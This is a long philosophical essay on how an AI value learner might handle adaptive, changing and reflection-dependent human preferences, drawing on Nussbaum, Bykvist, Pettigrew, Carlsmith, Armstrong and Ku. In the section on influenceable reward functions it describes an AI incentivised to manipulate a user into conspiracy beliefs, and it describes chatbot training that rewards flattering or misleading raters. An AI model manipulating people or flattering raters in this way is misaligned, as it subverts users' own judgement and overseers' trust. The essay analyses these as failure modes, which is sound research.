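Even a perfect measure of stability would not show that stable preferences deserve more weight. Someone who always gives the kidney to the patient with the most years to gain will never change an answer and can ignore the other seven facts. In the kidney study, people with steady answers tended to use fewer facts. Participants who completed all five sessions also scored how much each fact had influenced them. The steady groups' scores matched their choices least well, because they rated more facts as important than they appeared to use. This gap did not appear when people ranked the facts or described their strategy in words, so the evidence is weak. But it suggests that a learner that gave stable preferences more weight could favour a simple rule over things the same person says are important.

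Deprivation can also make a preference stable. Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* describes Jayamma, an Indian woman who worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Jayamma didn't complain, because she thought this was how things were and would be. Nussbaum also met severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. Until a government programme reached them, they apparently felt no anger about this and did not consider themselves malnourished. If someone had asked them every week whether they were content with their water, their answers might never have changed.

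The multiplication rule would favour leaving things as they were. Suppose Jayamma's acceptance of her wages has a strength of 3, a confidence of 1 and a stability of 1. She has also begun to wonder whether she deserves equal pay, and her wish for it has a strength of 6, a confidence of 0.6 and a stability of 0.5. Multiplying the three numbers gives her acceptance a weight of 3 and her wish for equal pay a weight of 1.8.

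The philosopher Jon Elster compared people who adapt in this way to the fox in the fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains the change as an unconscious reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Nussbaum applies the idea more broadly, to people who adjust their desires to the only life they know. Jayamma may never have wanted what was out of her reach.

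Elster thought that adaptive preferences could usually be recognised because they reverse when circumstances change. Someone who prefers the city while living in it but the country after moving there has adapted, whereas a preference that comes from learning and experience is likely to last. Asking the same question again therefore can't detect adaptation while a person's circumstances stay the same, because a preference adapted to deprivation will look stable for as long as the deprivation continues.

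In Andhra Pradesh the circumstances did change. After the programme, the women washed more often, protected their food from flies, and demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government. Nussbaum reports that they would not choose to go back. Their view carries more weight than their earlier contentment because they now know both ways of living. But refusing to go back doesn't always prove that a person's life has improved. An addict may refuse too, and some people would be content with whichever life they ended up in, married or single, so their refusal wouldn't show which was better.

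Perhaps Jayamma never preferred lower pay. She may have been unwilling to waste effort on something she couldn't change, and would have taken equal pay at once if the kiln had offered it. If so, the learner would be wrong to treat her resignation as a preference. It could correct this mistake by asking about options she doesn't have, though that wouldn't help with a woman who believes she deserves less.

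### Knowing where a preference came from

Defenders of reflection can reply that a woman who believes this hasn't reflected enough, because she hasn't considered how she came to believe it. Nussbaum reports that Elster and the philosopher Gerald Dworkin both want people to examine the origins of their desires, to check that these aren't just habits. Brandt's test for desires already includes this. One of his examples is a wealthy man who grew up fatherless during the Depression and is so anxious to save for his old age that he eats stale bread and buys second-hand clothes, which makes his family unhappy. Brandt expected this desire to shrink once the man understood its cause.

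Learning where a desire came from might not remove it. A woman can know exactly who taught her that she is worth less than a man and still believe it. *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005) argues that tests requiring full information fail to exclude desires that oppression has deformed, and adds the requirement that the person appreciate her equal worth. The revised test excludes such desires, but it does so through a moral judgement rather than knowledge of where they came from.

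Examining origins can also discredit harmless or good preferences. As a child, Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and other children want to fly like birds. Most people drop such wishes because they can't fulfil them, as the fox did with the grapes, and are probably better off. Brandt also distrusted desires that people absorb from their culture and would not have acquired from experience alone, such as a contempt for collecting rubbish. Nussbaum points out that an untaught child might also lack a hatred of cruelty, a love of free speech and a concern for the poor.

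Nussbaum makes the same point about videos. Poor Indian women who watched films of women like themselves employed as health workers became more confident that they could do such work too. Other videos could teach women to hide in the house all day. In either case, a viewer might know that her new preference came from a video. Nussbaum thinks we call only the first change progress because we already value self-respect and economic independence, and she doubts that any purely formal test could distinguish the two changes.

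Nussbaum seems right that a preference's origin can't show whether the preference is good, but it can show what the preference's stability is evidence of. If Jayamma has only ever known unequal pay, her years of acceptance are no evidence of how she would compare it with equal pay. Similarly, the man who has only eaten chocolate ice cream can't yet say whether he prefers it to vanilla. The learner can treat equal versus unequal pay as a comparison Jayamma hasn't made yet, without having to call her preference deformed or reduce its weight.

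This also helps explain why giving up on flying is different. Nobody can give a child wings, so reviving the wish would only cause frustration, but the kiln could pay women equally. When something people have stopped wanting becomes possible, a learner has good reason to ask them about it again.

Asking again also avoids much of the paternalism that critics see in arguments like Nussbaum's. Nussbaum is writing about the basic principles of a state, which she wants to give people opportunities without forcing anyone to use them. An assistant could tell Jayamma what other employers pay, introduce her to women who have won equal wages, and let her decide. It should ask her in private, since women living under oppression often say different things to people they trust. If she is still content after that, the learner has much better evidence that she prefers her present life.

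The assistant would still need some idea of what is valuable, because it can't show her every possible life and must choose among them. If it chose badly, it could persuade her to want less, as the second kind of video might.

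## Married or single: preferences that reverse with the outcome

If Jayamma tries living on equal pay, her view of it will probably settle. With some choices, a person's view never settles, because making the choice changes the preferences they would use to judge it. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) describes someone deciding whether to marry. If he marries, he will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that his own falls short, and prefer to be single. If he stays single, his standards will be less demanding and he will prefer to be married.

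Bykvist represents cases like this with a grid of numbers. A positive number means the person favours a life, a negative number means he dislikes it, and zero means he is indifferent.

| | Married life | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| His attitudes if he marries | −2 | 0 |
| His attitudes if he stays single | 8 | 6 |

In each row he prefers the life he doesn't have. If an assistant asks him in ten years, he will say he should have stayed single if he married, and that he should have married if he stayed single. He doesn't contradict himself in either case, though this looks like what Yudkowsky called muddle.

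A stability score doesn't help either. The bachelor's wish to marry could last all his life if he never acts on it, but it will disappear if he does. To predict whether the wish will survive, the learner must first assume that he will marry or that he won't.

### Content with either life

In Bykvist's mirror case, a philosopher can either take a teaching job in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden. She will come to prefer whichever life she chooses.

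| | Oxford | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Her attitudes if she moves to Oxford | 0 | −2 |
| Her attitudes if she moves to Sweden | 6 | 8 |

An assistant that needed only her later approval would have no reason to choose Sweden over Oxford, even though she would love her life in Sweden and be indifferent to her life in Oxford.

Policymakers face the same difficulty with nudges, which steer people by changing how options are presented, without forbidding any of them. A common test is whether a nudge makes people better off by their own judgement. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) argues that this test gives no unique answer for life-changing choices, because people might be happy with whichever option they chose.

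Later approval can even favour an option that is plainly worse. In an example from *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018), Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. But if she doesn't wait, she will love her child and prefer that child to any other she could have had, so she will be glad she went ahead.

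Deborah would be just as glad if she waited, so Pettigrew lets her present preference for waiting break the tie. Pettigrew also thinks that "I'll be glad I did it" rests on the wrong comparison, namely how one later self would rank the two outcomes. In his view, we should compare how much Deborah would value each outcome if she were living with it.

### Two principles that conflict

Bykvist shows that even relying only on cases where the possible selves agree leads to trouble. Suppose that the bachelor, if married, would be indifferent to his life but would dislike the thought of being single.

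| | Married life | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| His attitudes if he marries | 0 | −2 |
| His attitudes if he stays single | 8 | 6 |

He now prefers marriage whether he marries or stays single. Under a principle that Bykvist calls Dominance, one life is better for someone than another if he would prefer it whichever of the two he led, so marriage is better for him.

A second principle, World-Bound Well-Being, is that a life is good for someone exactly when he would favour it while living it. He would favour his life if he were single (at 6) but not if he were married (at 0). The single life is good for him and the married life is not, so marriage can't be better for him, which contradicts the first principle.

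An example of Pettigrew's supports Bykvist's rejection of Dominance. A cafeteria offers two menus. On the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then you eat the sorbet. On the second, you take a pill that makes you hate the sorbet and hate the ice cream slightly less, and then you eat the ice cream. You would prefer the ice cream after either pill, but the first menu is obviously better, because you would love what you ate.

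Bykvist would let each possible self judge only the life that self would lead. In the tables, this means comparing the top left number with the bottom right one. The original bachelor should stay single, by 6 to −2, and the philosopher should move to Sweden, by 8 to 0. Regret doesn't have to be counted separately, because a person's attitude to his life as a whole already reflects any regret he feels.

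Telling the bachelor what will happen might remove the problem if his wish to marry is conditional. Bykvist observes that many people want to be married only if they would go on wanting it, and they would lose the wish on hearing the forecast. A wish based on an ideal doesn't have this condition. Someone who values honesty wants to be honest even if she later stops caring about it, and someone who thinks marriage is sacred may want to marry although he knows he will regret it. An assistant should give the bachelor its forecast in either case, because his reaction will show which kind of wish he has.

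The solution requires comparing how strongly different possible selves feel. This is easy when one self likes his life and the other dislikes his, but harder when both like theirs. A more serious problem is that the solution favours whichever self is easiest to please. Jayamma might rate a life of unequal pay highly if it were the only life she knew. Bykvist assumes that every attitude in the tables is rational, autonomous and authentic, so the solution needs some other test to exclude attitudes that aren't.

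### The present self, the later self or a mixture

Bykvist also assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life, which leaves out the attitudes the person has when choosing. The bachelor is single now, so suppose his present attitudes are those in the single row. By those attitudes he should marry, because marriage scores 8 and staying single scores 6. But if only his present attitudes count, the attitudes he would have once married are ignored.

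Pettigrew gives a lighter example. If Erik pays an extra £50 into his pension this month, he will get a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety, so his present tastes are a poor guide to whether he should pay.

Pettigrew proposes a weighted mixture:

value of an option = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + …

Each U is the value that one of the person's past, present or future selves gives to the life the option leads to, and the weights α add up to 1. If the person is unsure what will happen, she averages over the possibilities using her present probabilities. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* compares the weights to moral duties. Future selves should count because the decision affects them, and past selves may have made sacrifices that now benefit the person.

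If the bachelor gives his later self a weight of α and his present self a weight of 1 − α, marriage is worth 8(1 − α) − 2α = 8 − 10α and staying single is worth 6. He should stay single if α is more than 0.2. The mixture gives a definite answer only after someone has chosen the weights.

Pettigrew rejects equal weights, the simplest choice, because of cases like Aneri's. Aneri can join the police or become a conservation officer. She now values the police life at 2 and the conservation life at 6. If she becomes a conservation officer, that 6 will not change, but police training would make her value conformity more, and she would then value the police life at 18. Under equal weights for one past, one present and one future self, joining the police is worth (2 + 2 + 18) ÷ 3 = 7.3, which is more than 6, so she should join.

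This may be harmless for Aneri, but by the same calculation, someone in an oppressive society could be better off learning to approve of the oppression than reducing it. Pettigrew therefore suggests giving less weight to selves whose values differ more from the present self's. If Aneri gives her future police self a weight below a quarter, she should choose conservation.

The discount protects her only if the weight falls fast enough. If police training could make her value the job at 100, any weight above about 4% would make her join. Pettigrew expects growing enthusiasm and falling weight to balance out in a similar case, but that depends on how steeply the weight falls.

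Discounting by distance also doesn't distinguish corruption from growth. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Giang values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does. If he spends more time with Gail, he will come to value it more. Discounting by distance would give that future self less weight, even though he has the values Giang wishes he had now. A learner could correct for this by using Giang's meta-preference to give more weight to a future self whose values he would welcome.

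### Experiences that nobody can assess in advance

So far the numbers for future selves have been known. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that for some choices a person cannot know them. Paul starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a scientist named Mary has lived all her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour. She still doesn't know what it is like to see red, so she can't know how much she will enjoy it.

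Paul thinks people who have never had a child are in the same position. Having one is *epistemically transformative*, which means that only the experience can teach someone what it is like. It is often *personally transformative* too, because it can replace a person's core preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love as another example of both. Paul concludes that it isn't rational to decide whether to have a child based on what you think it would be like for you.

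Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reply that people can estimate the value of such an experience without having had it. Pettigrew illustrates this with invented figures. Suppose 10% of parents value parenthood at 10, 60% at 3, and 30% at −12. Someone with no better information can calculate an expected value of 1 + 1.8 − 3.6 = −0.8 and compare it with the value of remaining childless.

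Paul objects that anyone who chose this way would be alienated from her own decision, because it would rest on facts about other people. Pettigrew answers that the chooser consults other parents only because their experience is evidence about what *she* would value.

Pettigrew seems right that a value learner can treat the unknown value of parenthood like any other uncertainty and average over it. But parents' reports come from people whose preferences parenthood may already have changed. They help predict how a later self would feel, but not how much weight that self should have. Many parents chose to have children, so their reports may also be a poor guide for someone who is undecided. And Paul's worry about alienation has more force if an assistant uses these reports to steer the person deciding without telling her than if she weighs them herself.

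### When the AI can change what people want

An AI adds a further difficulty because it can influence which later self the person becomes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting a person's reward function change over time and in response to the AI's actions. In the paper, a situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no single way of acting is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

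In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to Bob. He would score the first showing at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later showing at 100. An AI that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each later one, so from the third step onwards its total is higher than if it had not converted him.

This objective resembles Bykvist's solution because in both, each self judges what happens to it. A reasonable way to compare two lives can thus give an AI an incentive to manipulate people. Bykvist could reply that Bob's new attitudes aren't autonomous and shouldn't count, but then the AI would need a reliable test of autonomy.

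Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find problems with all of them. Five of them correspond closely to the proposals above.

| Whose scores count | Problem |
|---|---|
| The present self's | Derek longs to be a poet, so the AI pushes him into a life he will come to hate |
| Each self's, at the time | The AI converts Bob if it has at least three steps |
| The final self's | The AI converts Bob even if it has only one step |
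| Those of the selves he would have had without the AI | The AI can't help him improve on those selves' values, and may still push Derek |
| Every possible self's, each of whom must rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing | Often the AI may do nothing at all |

Carroll and colleagues liken standard chatbot training to using the final self's scores, because raters judge an answer after reading it. Such training rewards a chatbot for flattering or misleading the raters. Using the scores of the selves a person would have had without the AI is similar to Armstrong's restriction to futures free of the AI's undue influence.

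Carroll and colleagues propose the last objective themselves and admit it is very cautious. If doing nothing leaves the original bachelor single, the AI must not encourage him to marry, because his married self would object. But if the wedding is booked and will go ahead unless someone acts, the AI must not help him cancel it, because his single self would object. What the AI may do therefore depends on what happens by default, as it did with Nadia's television.

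The rule can also be too permissive, because it works much like Dominance. In the altered table, both of the bachelor's possible selves prefer marriage, so the AI may steer him from a life he would value at 6 to one he would feel indifferent about. Cardiff University's *Nudging for Changing Selves* describes a similar case. Someone values both parenthood and a childless life highly, but slightly prefers parenthood. If she became a parent, she would value parenthood very little and a childless life even less. She would welcome a nudge towards parenthood both before and after, but it would lead her to a life she hardly valued.

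### Approval from the final preference state

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will inevitably shape what people want, and try to set limits on how. One of their conditions is *reflective endorsement*. Let τ be the whole course of events, including how the person's preferences and beliefs change, and let θ_T be the person's preferences at the final time T. The condition is

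D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where D is the person's dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by those final preferences, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. D is high if the person would now prefer some readily available change to the course of events.

Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure D. One simple measure is how much more highly the person values the alternative life than his own. The original bachelor's dissatisfaction is then 2 whether he marries or not, so a tolerance of 1 forbids both lives and a tolerance of 2 allows both. The philosopher's dissatisfaction is 0 in either city, so the condition always allows both. The condition doesn't help to choose between the options in either case.

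An AI could also meet the condition, taken alone, by shaping the final state. Bob ends up a satisfied conspiracy theorist, so his conversion meets it. With a tolerance of 1, the AI could make the bachelor's marriage acceptable just by raising his opinion of it by one point. It could also make divorce so difficult that no better alternative was readily available.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their condition also depends on the choice of T. A marriage might meet it on the honeymoon and fail it five years later. They mention measuring endorsement over a period instead.

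They combine this condition with others. The AI's goal is the person's true well-being, which it has to estimate. The other conditions limit how far and how fast it may move the person's preferences from where they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The AI must not increase the expected error in factual beliefs that shape those preferences, and when it is unsure what the person wants, it should favour keeping their options open. These rules should prevent Bob's conversion if the conspiracy theories are false, and they would discourage the AI from obstructing a divorce.

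They still leave gaps. The limit on influence restricts how much the AI changes someone's preferences, but not whether it uses good reasons or flattery, and a one-point change might fall within the limit. The limit also compares *average* preferences with and without the AI's influence. An AI that was equally likely to make someone strongly in favor of marriage or just as strongly opposed to it could leave the average unchanged, even though it would drastically change the person either way.

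Armstrong suggests judging the outcome by preferences that the AI didn't shape, which would remove much of the motive for manipulation. But this wouldn't settle the bachelor's case, because marriage, not the assistant, changes his preferences. Someone still has to decide how much his married self should count. The assistant can tell him what it expects if he marries and if he stays single, and leave the decision to him. If it has to act without asking, it should set the weights before it acts, because his later answer will depend on what it did.

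## One person, several possible ends of reflection

Marriage reversed the bachelor's preferences. Thinking can also change what people want, and what they end up wanting may depend on what they happen to think about first.

Suppose Nadia inherits £100,000 and decides to give it all away. Before choosing where, she reads two books. One argues that a stranger on another continent matters as much as a neighbour, and the other argues that people owe most to those they live among. Her view lies on a scale from −10, for giving everything to her home town, to 10, for giving everything to strangers abroad, and she starts at 0. The first book she reads moves her 6 points. By then she has a view to defend, so the second moves her back only 2. She ends at 4 if she starts with the book about strangers and at −4 if she starts with the other, and rereading the books doesn't change her view in either case.

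Both views are stable under reflection, because whichever one Nadia reaches, she has considered all the arguments and would not change her mind by thinking longer. But the two views conflict, and she gives up her original view whichever order she reads the books in. More information won't settle the matter, because she reads all the books either way, and unlike the two descriptions of liposuction, they contain real arguments.

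Nadia might be troubled to learn that her conclusion depended on the order in which she read the books. If one of the books is right, a way of thinking that can lead to opposite conclusions from the same arguments is unreliable, and she should become less sure of hers. But if what is good for her to do depends only on what she would conclude, neither conclusion is an error, and it's unclear what she should correct.

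### Values without a slot to read them from

Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* examines this problem in a theory he calls idealising subjectivism. On this theory, something is valuable for a person if, and *because*, an idealised version of that person would favour it. Carlsmith is drawn to the theory but finds three problems in it. Attempts to say which idealisation counts tend to be circular. The result may be indeterminate, because different procedures lead the same person to different conclusions. And the theory encourages passivity, because someone who treats an ideal self as an authority never quite decides anything.

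Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose program has a slot for its goal, filled with "maximise paperclips". An engineer could make Clippy far more intelligent and check that the slot's contents hadn't changed. But the engineer could learn Clippy's goal just by reading the slot, without idealising Clippy at all. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, only a tangle of beliefs, habits and desires. According to the theory, a person's values are whatever idealisation makes of that tangle. We therefore can't require the idealisation procedure to leave their values unchanged, or to track an independent truth about value. Some procedures are still clearly wrong, since enough rewiring could make anyone want to eat bricks.

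What a person would want with full information may not be a safe guide to what they should want now. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a descendant of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines, which compute something he can't explain to the original Joe. He says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Joe can create either that world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Joe would agree if he went through the same process. But just as a dog's owner shouldn't consult a galaxy-brained version of the dog about whether to have it put down, it doesn't follow that Joe should agree now.

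More ordinary influences raise the same doubt. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hasn't read it might call its effect brainwashing, but after reading it he would call it insight. Asking whether an influence would have worked whatever its content, as a drug might, is an imperfect way to tell the two apart. People become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and few would call that brainwashing. The novel works because of its content, yet an altruist might still call its effect brainwashing.

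### Choosing the procedure

A defender of the theory could choose a procedure without consulting the person's attitudes. Full information is the natural candidate, because someone who has it has nothing left to learn from the world. This helps Carlsmith's Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is a robot with no feelings. It does much less for Giovanni, who believes three things:

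- it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit;
- it is fine to buy a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child;
- there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

Giovanni must give up at least one of these, and he can't work out which by learning more about suits or children. He might prefer simple principles to intuitions. Scientists can defend simplicity by arguing that simple theories are often true, but on this view Giovanni has no independent moral truth to appeal to.

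Using the procedure that the person already favours has other drawbacks. Giovanni may be as torn about how to reason as he is about suits. It is also unclear why his preferences about reasoning should override his other preferences. Harriet, in another of Carlsmith's cases, wants a colleague to fail and wishes that she didn't. Both desires are hers, so anyone defending this approach must explain why the second should take priority. People can also be wrong about procedures. Someone who learned that their favourite method of reflection would make them abandon a person they love might reasonably conclude that the method is flawed.

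The remaining option is the procedure the person would favour if idealised, but to find that out we must first decide how to idealise them. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting system is the one the best voting system would elect. It hardly helps to require that the person who emerges from a procedure approve of it, because someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips would approve of the brainwashing. There is also no obvious place to stop adding checks. If ten copies of the person think for a thousand years while ten more check each step, we can always ask for a hundred copies or a billion years.

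The circularity is a bigger problem for the theory than for a value learner, because a theory that defines value by a procedure's output has to identify the right procedure, while a learner only needs one that is better than the alternatives. Carlsmith also allows that some vagueness may be tolerable, as it is with the word "bald". His possible ideal selves might disagree about many things but still nearly all reject a life of torturing cats.

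### Mahatma Armstrong

Even if every procedure led to the same values, the person might have good reason not to want them. In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong (2013) imagines his own values changing in stages. Armstrong 1 wants to care more about other people. Armstrong 2 cares about all humans equally and starts to care more about animals. Armstrong 3 sees no reason to rank humans above other sentient creatures. Armstrong 4 finds sentience hard to define and extends his concern to all living things. Armstrong 5 finds life hard to define too, so he includes everything worthwhile, such as art. Armstrong 6 reflects that anything might be beautiful to someone, so he values everything. Armstrong 7 notices that animals eat each other and damage valuable rocks, so he decides to destroy all life and preserve whatever is left.

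In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky imagines showing this sequence to a young AI as an example of how extrapolation should not work. The AI asks him to identify the first forbidden step and state the rule that forbids it. Other commenters disagreed about which step that was. One chose the first, because "more altruism" is too vague a goal to preserve anyone's values, and another chose the last, because the earlier steps at least had reasons.

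Some of those reasons are poor. For example, the lack of a sharp boundary between living and non-living things doesn't show that a virus matters as much as a child. But Armstrong invites readers who dislike his example to substitute their own, and better reasoning at each step would not remove the underlying problem, which is that approval need not carry over from one step to the next. Armstrong 1 can approve of becoming Armstrong 2, who approves of becoming Armstrong 3, without himself approving of Armstrong 3, let alone Armstrong 7. Suppose each self welcomes a successor whose values differ from his own by one unit but would reject anyone more than three units away. After six such steps, Armstrong 7 can be six units away from Armstrong 1, who would therefore reject him.

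One commenter suggested that the AI require the present person's approval for each change of values, given everything that change would lead to. Armstrong 1 would then refuse to start. But the commenter pointed out that a committed racist who foresaw losing his prejudice would also refuse. As a compromise, they proposed allowing only two or three steps away from the person's current values. This would stop at Armstrong 3 or 4, but the limit depends on what counts as one step, because the same number of steps would take him only half as far if we divided every change in half.

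Armstrong wants his initial values to dominate when the conflict is large. He gives Armstrong 7's values no credit for having developed from his own, because torture could also lead him from his present values to almost any others. This is a sensible precaution for a powerful AI, though it protects prejudices as well as good values. Showing the person the reasons for each step, as well as the final values, would help. Armstrong 1 could then point to the bad argument about viruses, and the racist might find that he had no answer to the argument against him.

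The story also shows why agreement among simulations can mislead. Armstrong suggests looking at how many end points a process has. If ten trillion different starting points led to only a thousand end points, he would conclude that the process was flawed, because it would be shaping the result more than people's initial values would. A commenter replied that there may be far fewer satisfactory end points than starting points, and the count alone can't distinguish between these two explanations.

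### Acting where the end points agree

Yudkowsky has said that "coherent" in coherent extrapolated volition is an instruction for the AI to act only on the coherent parts of people's extrapolated volition, not a prediction that extrapolated people will be coherent. Where reflection has several "attractors" (end points it tends to settle into), the AI should keep acceptable options open for each and not choose between them itself.

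At either end point of her reflection, Nadia would want to give the money away and would not want to lose it at a casino. The assistant could protect the money from fraud, move it to a better savings account, and leave the choice of cause to her. This approach works well when waiting does little harm and most of the people someone might become would want to keep the same things.

The amount of common ground may change as extrapolation goes further. In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky notes that accounting for someone's wish to be a better person can make their future either more or less predictable. Someone unsure whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. But if someone is unsure what sort of person to become, that doubt could affect millions of later decisions, leaving the AI little to act on.

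### Ku's weighted continuations

June Ku's project MetaEthical.AI tries to combine a person's possible futures instead of acting only where they agree. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) introduced it as computer code, on the assumption that the AI has unlimited computing power and a complete model of the world and of the brains in it. The procedure is therefore a definition of what a real system should approximate. Together with *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019), it gives roughly these steps:

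1. The AI finds the decision algorithm that best describes the person's brain. Translating a brain state into the algorithm's terms and running the algorithm must give the same result as running the brain and then translating. The AI favours descriptions that are short, explain a lot, and make the person's beliefs and choices coherent.
2. In that algorithm it identifies the person's higher-order standards, which are the ones they use to decide what to value or how to decide.
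3. It simulates every way the person might continue from their present state.
4. It gives more weight to continuations that satisfy the person's higher-order standards better, that are more likely, and that have more "agential identity", meaning that unrelated influences have distorted their values less.
5. It merges the continuations' utility functions, using these weights, with a social welfare function. This is a rule that economists normally use to combine the preferences of different people.
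6. It translates each person's merged utility function into events in the world, then uses a social welfare function again to combine everyone's.

Suppose the AI scores each feature of a continuation from 0 to 1 and multiplies the scores to get its weight. In one continuation, Nadia scores 0.9 for satisfying her own standards and 0.9 for identity, because little has distorted her view, but the likelihood is only 0.2. The weight is 0.162. In another, she again scores 0.9 for her standards and the likelihood is 0.6, but a charity's advertising has shaped much of her view, so she scores 0.2 for identity. The weight is 0.108, which is lower despite the higher likelihood because less of this continuation is Nadia's own doing.

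A commenter on the summary asked how Ku could tell a distortion from a personal trait, since much of what makes people unique might count as distortion. Ku replied that a distortion is any change in value that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own higher-order standards, such as a change due to noise, bias or mere association. Ku doesn't measure people against a universal norm, and expects their standards to overlap but differ subtly. Two people with the same standard could still reach different values if its result depended on their present state.

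Ku's definition is clear, but it relies heavily on standards that people may not have. Suppose Nadia comes to love jazz because a friend she adores plays it. Under the definition, the change is her own if she thinks it good to let friends shape her tastes, and a distortion if she thinks tastes should rest on the music alone. If she has never considered the matter, the definition seems to count the change as a distortion, although many people would call it an ordinary part of becoming who they are.

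The definition doesn't settle the case of the two books either. Nadia's standard may be to test new arguments against what she already has good reason to believe, and she may follow it in both reading orders. Both continuations then satisfy the definition, and the AI has to merge them. Mahatma Armstrong is harder to classify. Each of his selves changes to meet a standard he holds at the time, so a filter that used each self's current standards could let Armstrong 7 through. A filter that used Armstrong 1's standards might exclude Armstrong 7, but it might also exclude real moral progress.

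In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021), a critic objected that people's fundamental norms leave their moral views badly underdetermined, and that competition for status shapes much of what the norms leave open. Some people might want to freeze their views to protect their standing. Ku answered that the theory follows only correct reasoning from a person's norms and excludes such influences. Ku thinks these influences are a bigger problem for a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that simulates the whole person, biases included, because the simulated people might go subtly mad or gradually turn into someone else. But Ku had conceded in 2019 that brains are too messy for an AI to extract the standards and apply them directly, which is why the procedure simulates continuations. Ku's method therefore faces some of the same risk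 and relies on the identity weights to limit it.

### What sixty per cent measures

Suppose the assistant simulates Nadia's reading and thinking 100 times. In 60 runs she settles on X, giving the money to strangers abroad, and in 40 she settles on Y, giving it to her home town. The multiplication rule would treat these shares as stability scores of 0.6 and 0.4, but it isn't obvious what the shares measure.

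They are not probabilities of being right. Suppose that there is a correct answer, that X and Y start out equally likely, and that each run independently has a 60% chance of finding it. The odds in favour of X are then

(0.6 ÷ 0.4)^(60 − 40) = 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300 to 1

so X is almost certainly right. But the runs aren't independent, because they all start with the same Nadia and the same two books. If the first book always decides the result, the 60 merely counts the runs in which she began with the book about strangers. Shuffling the books fairly would have given about 50. Weighting the runs by likelihood, as Ku does, makes the share a better forecast of what Nadia will come to think if nobody interferes. It would also make the share depend on which book her local shop displays in the window. And if no independent fact makes X or Y correct, there is no probability of being right to estimate.

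Fairness doesn't require dividing the money according to the shares, with £60,000 going abroad and £40,000 to the town. Fair division makes sense between people who each have a claim, but these 100 Nadias have none, because at most one of them will ever exist and the others lose nothing if she gets everything she wants. Nadia may still like the idea of dividing the money because she is drawn to both causes. That is a good reason to divide it, but it comes from her present values and doesn't particularly support 60–40 over an even split.

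If the assistant has to act, it can estimate how the person would rate the options at each end point. At both end points in the table, the person sees some merit in the cause they don't favor, and a year's delay lowers a rating by 1.

| What happens to the money | Rating at X | Rating at Y | Average, weighted 60–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All goes abroad | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| All goes to the town | 0 | 10 | 4 |
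| Even split | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Nadia reflects for a year, then decides | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Waiting ranks first as long as X's share is between 10% and 90%, because whichever Nadia emerges can give the money to the cause she favours. If waiting is impossible, the even split is best as long as X's share is between 30% and 70%, so the assistant doesn't need to know whether the 60 is accurate. It does need to know how strong each preference is. A commenter asked Ku how to use the merged ranking to choose between a middling outcome and an even gamble on the best or the worst, and Ku agreed that people's preferences would have to cover gambles as well as outcomes.

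The shares matter more when a decision can't be split or postponed. If a relative needs an answer tonight about selling the family home, and nobody can reach Nadia, the assistant may have to follow the 60%. Using the share as a tie-breaker is reasonable because she is a little more likely to end up content with the result. A 99–1 result would mean much more, provided it held up when the arguments were presented in many fair orders and Nadia didn't recoil from the end point as Armstrong 1 would from Armstrong 7.

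### Leaving the choice to the person

Carlsmith's third problem, passivity, is a reason to return the question to Nadia even when waiting has drawbacks. Suppose she believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and then she gets full information. She should now do whatever she would do in her present situation, which is to try to do what she should. This is circular. Since she is already her ideal self, she has no other ideal self to defer to and must make up her own mind.

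Carlsmith concludes that throughout reflection, people must make some choices that *create* their standards instead of conforming to them, including when they choose which books and advisers to trust. He describes a friend who was upset to think that his idealised self might turn out like the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that the friend can refuse to follow that self, because what he would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he must decide how to respond to it.

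Ideal selves can still give advice. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and see how his actions affect other people. He trusts it partly because it is no cleverer than he is. If the ghost built a civilisation of copies and new minds to continue the enquiry, he would trust its early reports, but trust later ones less as they became harder to understand.

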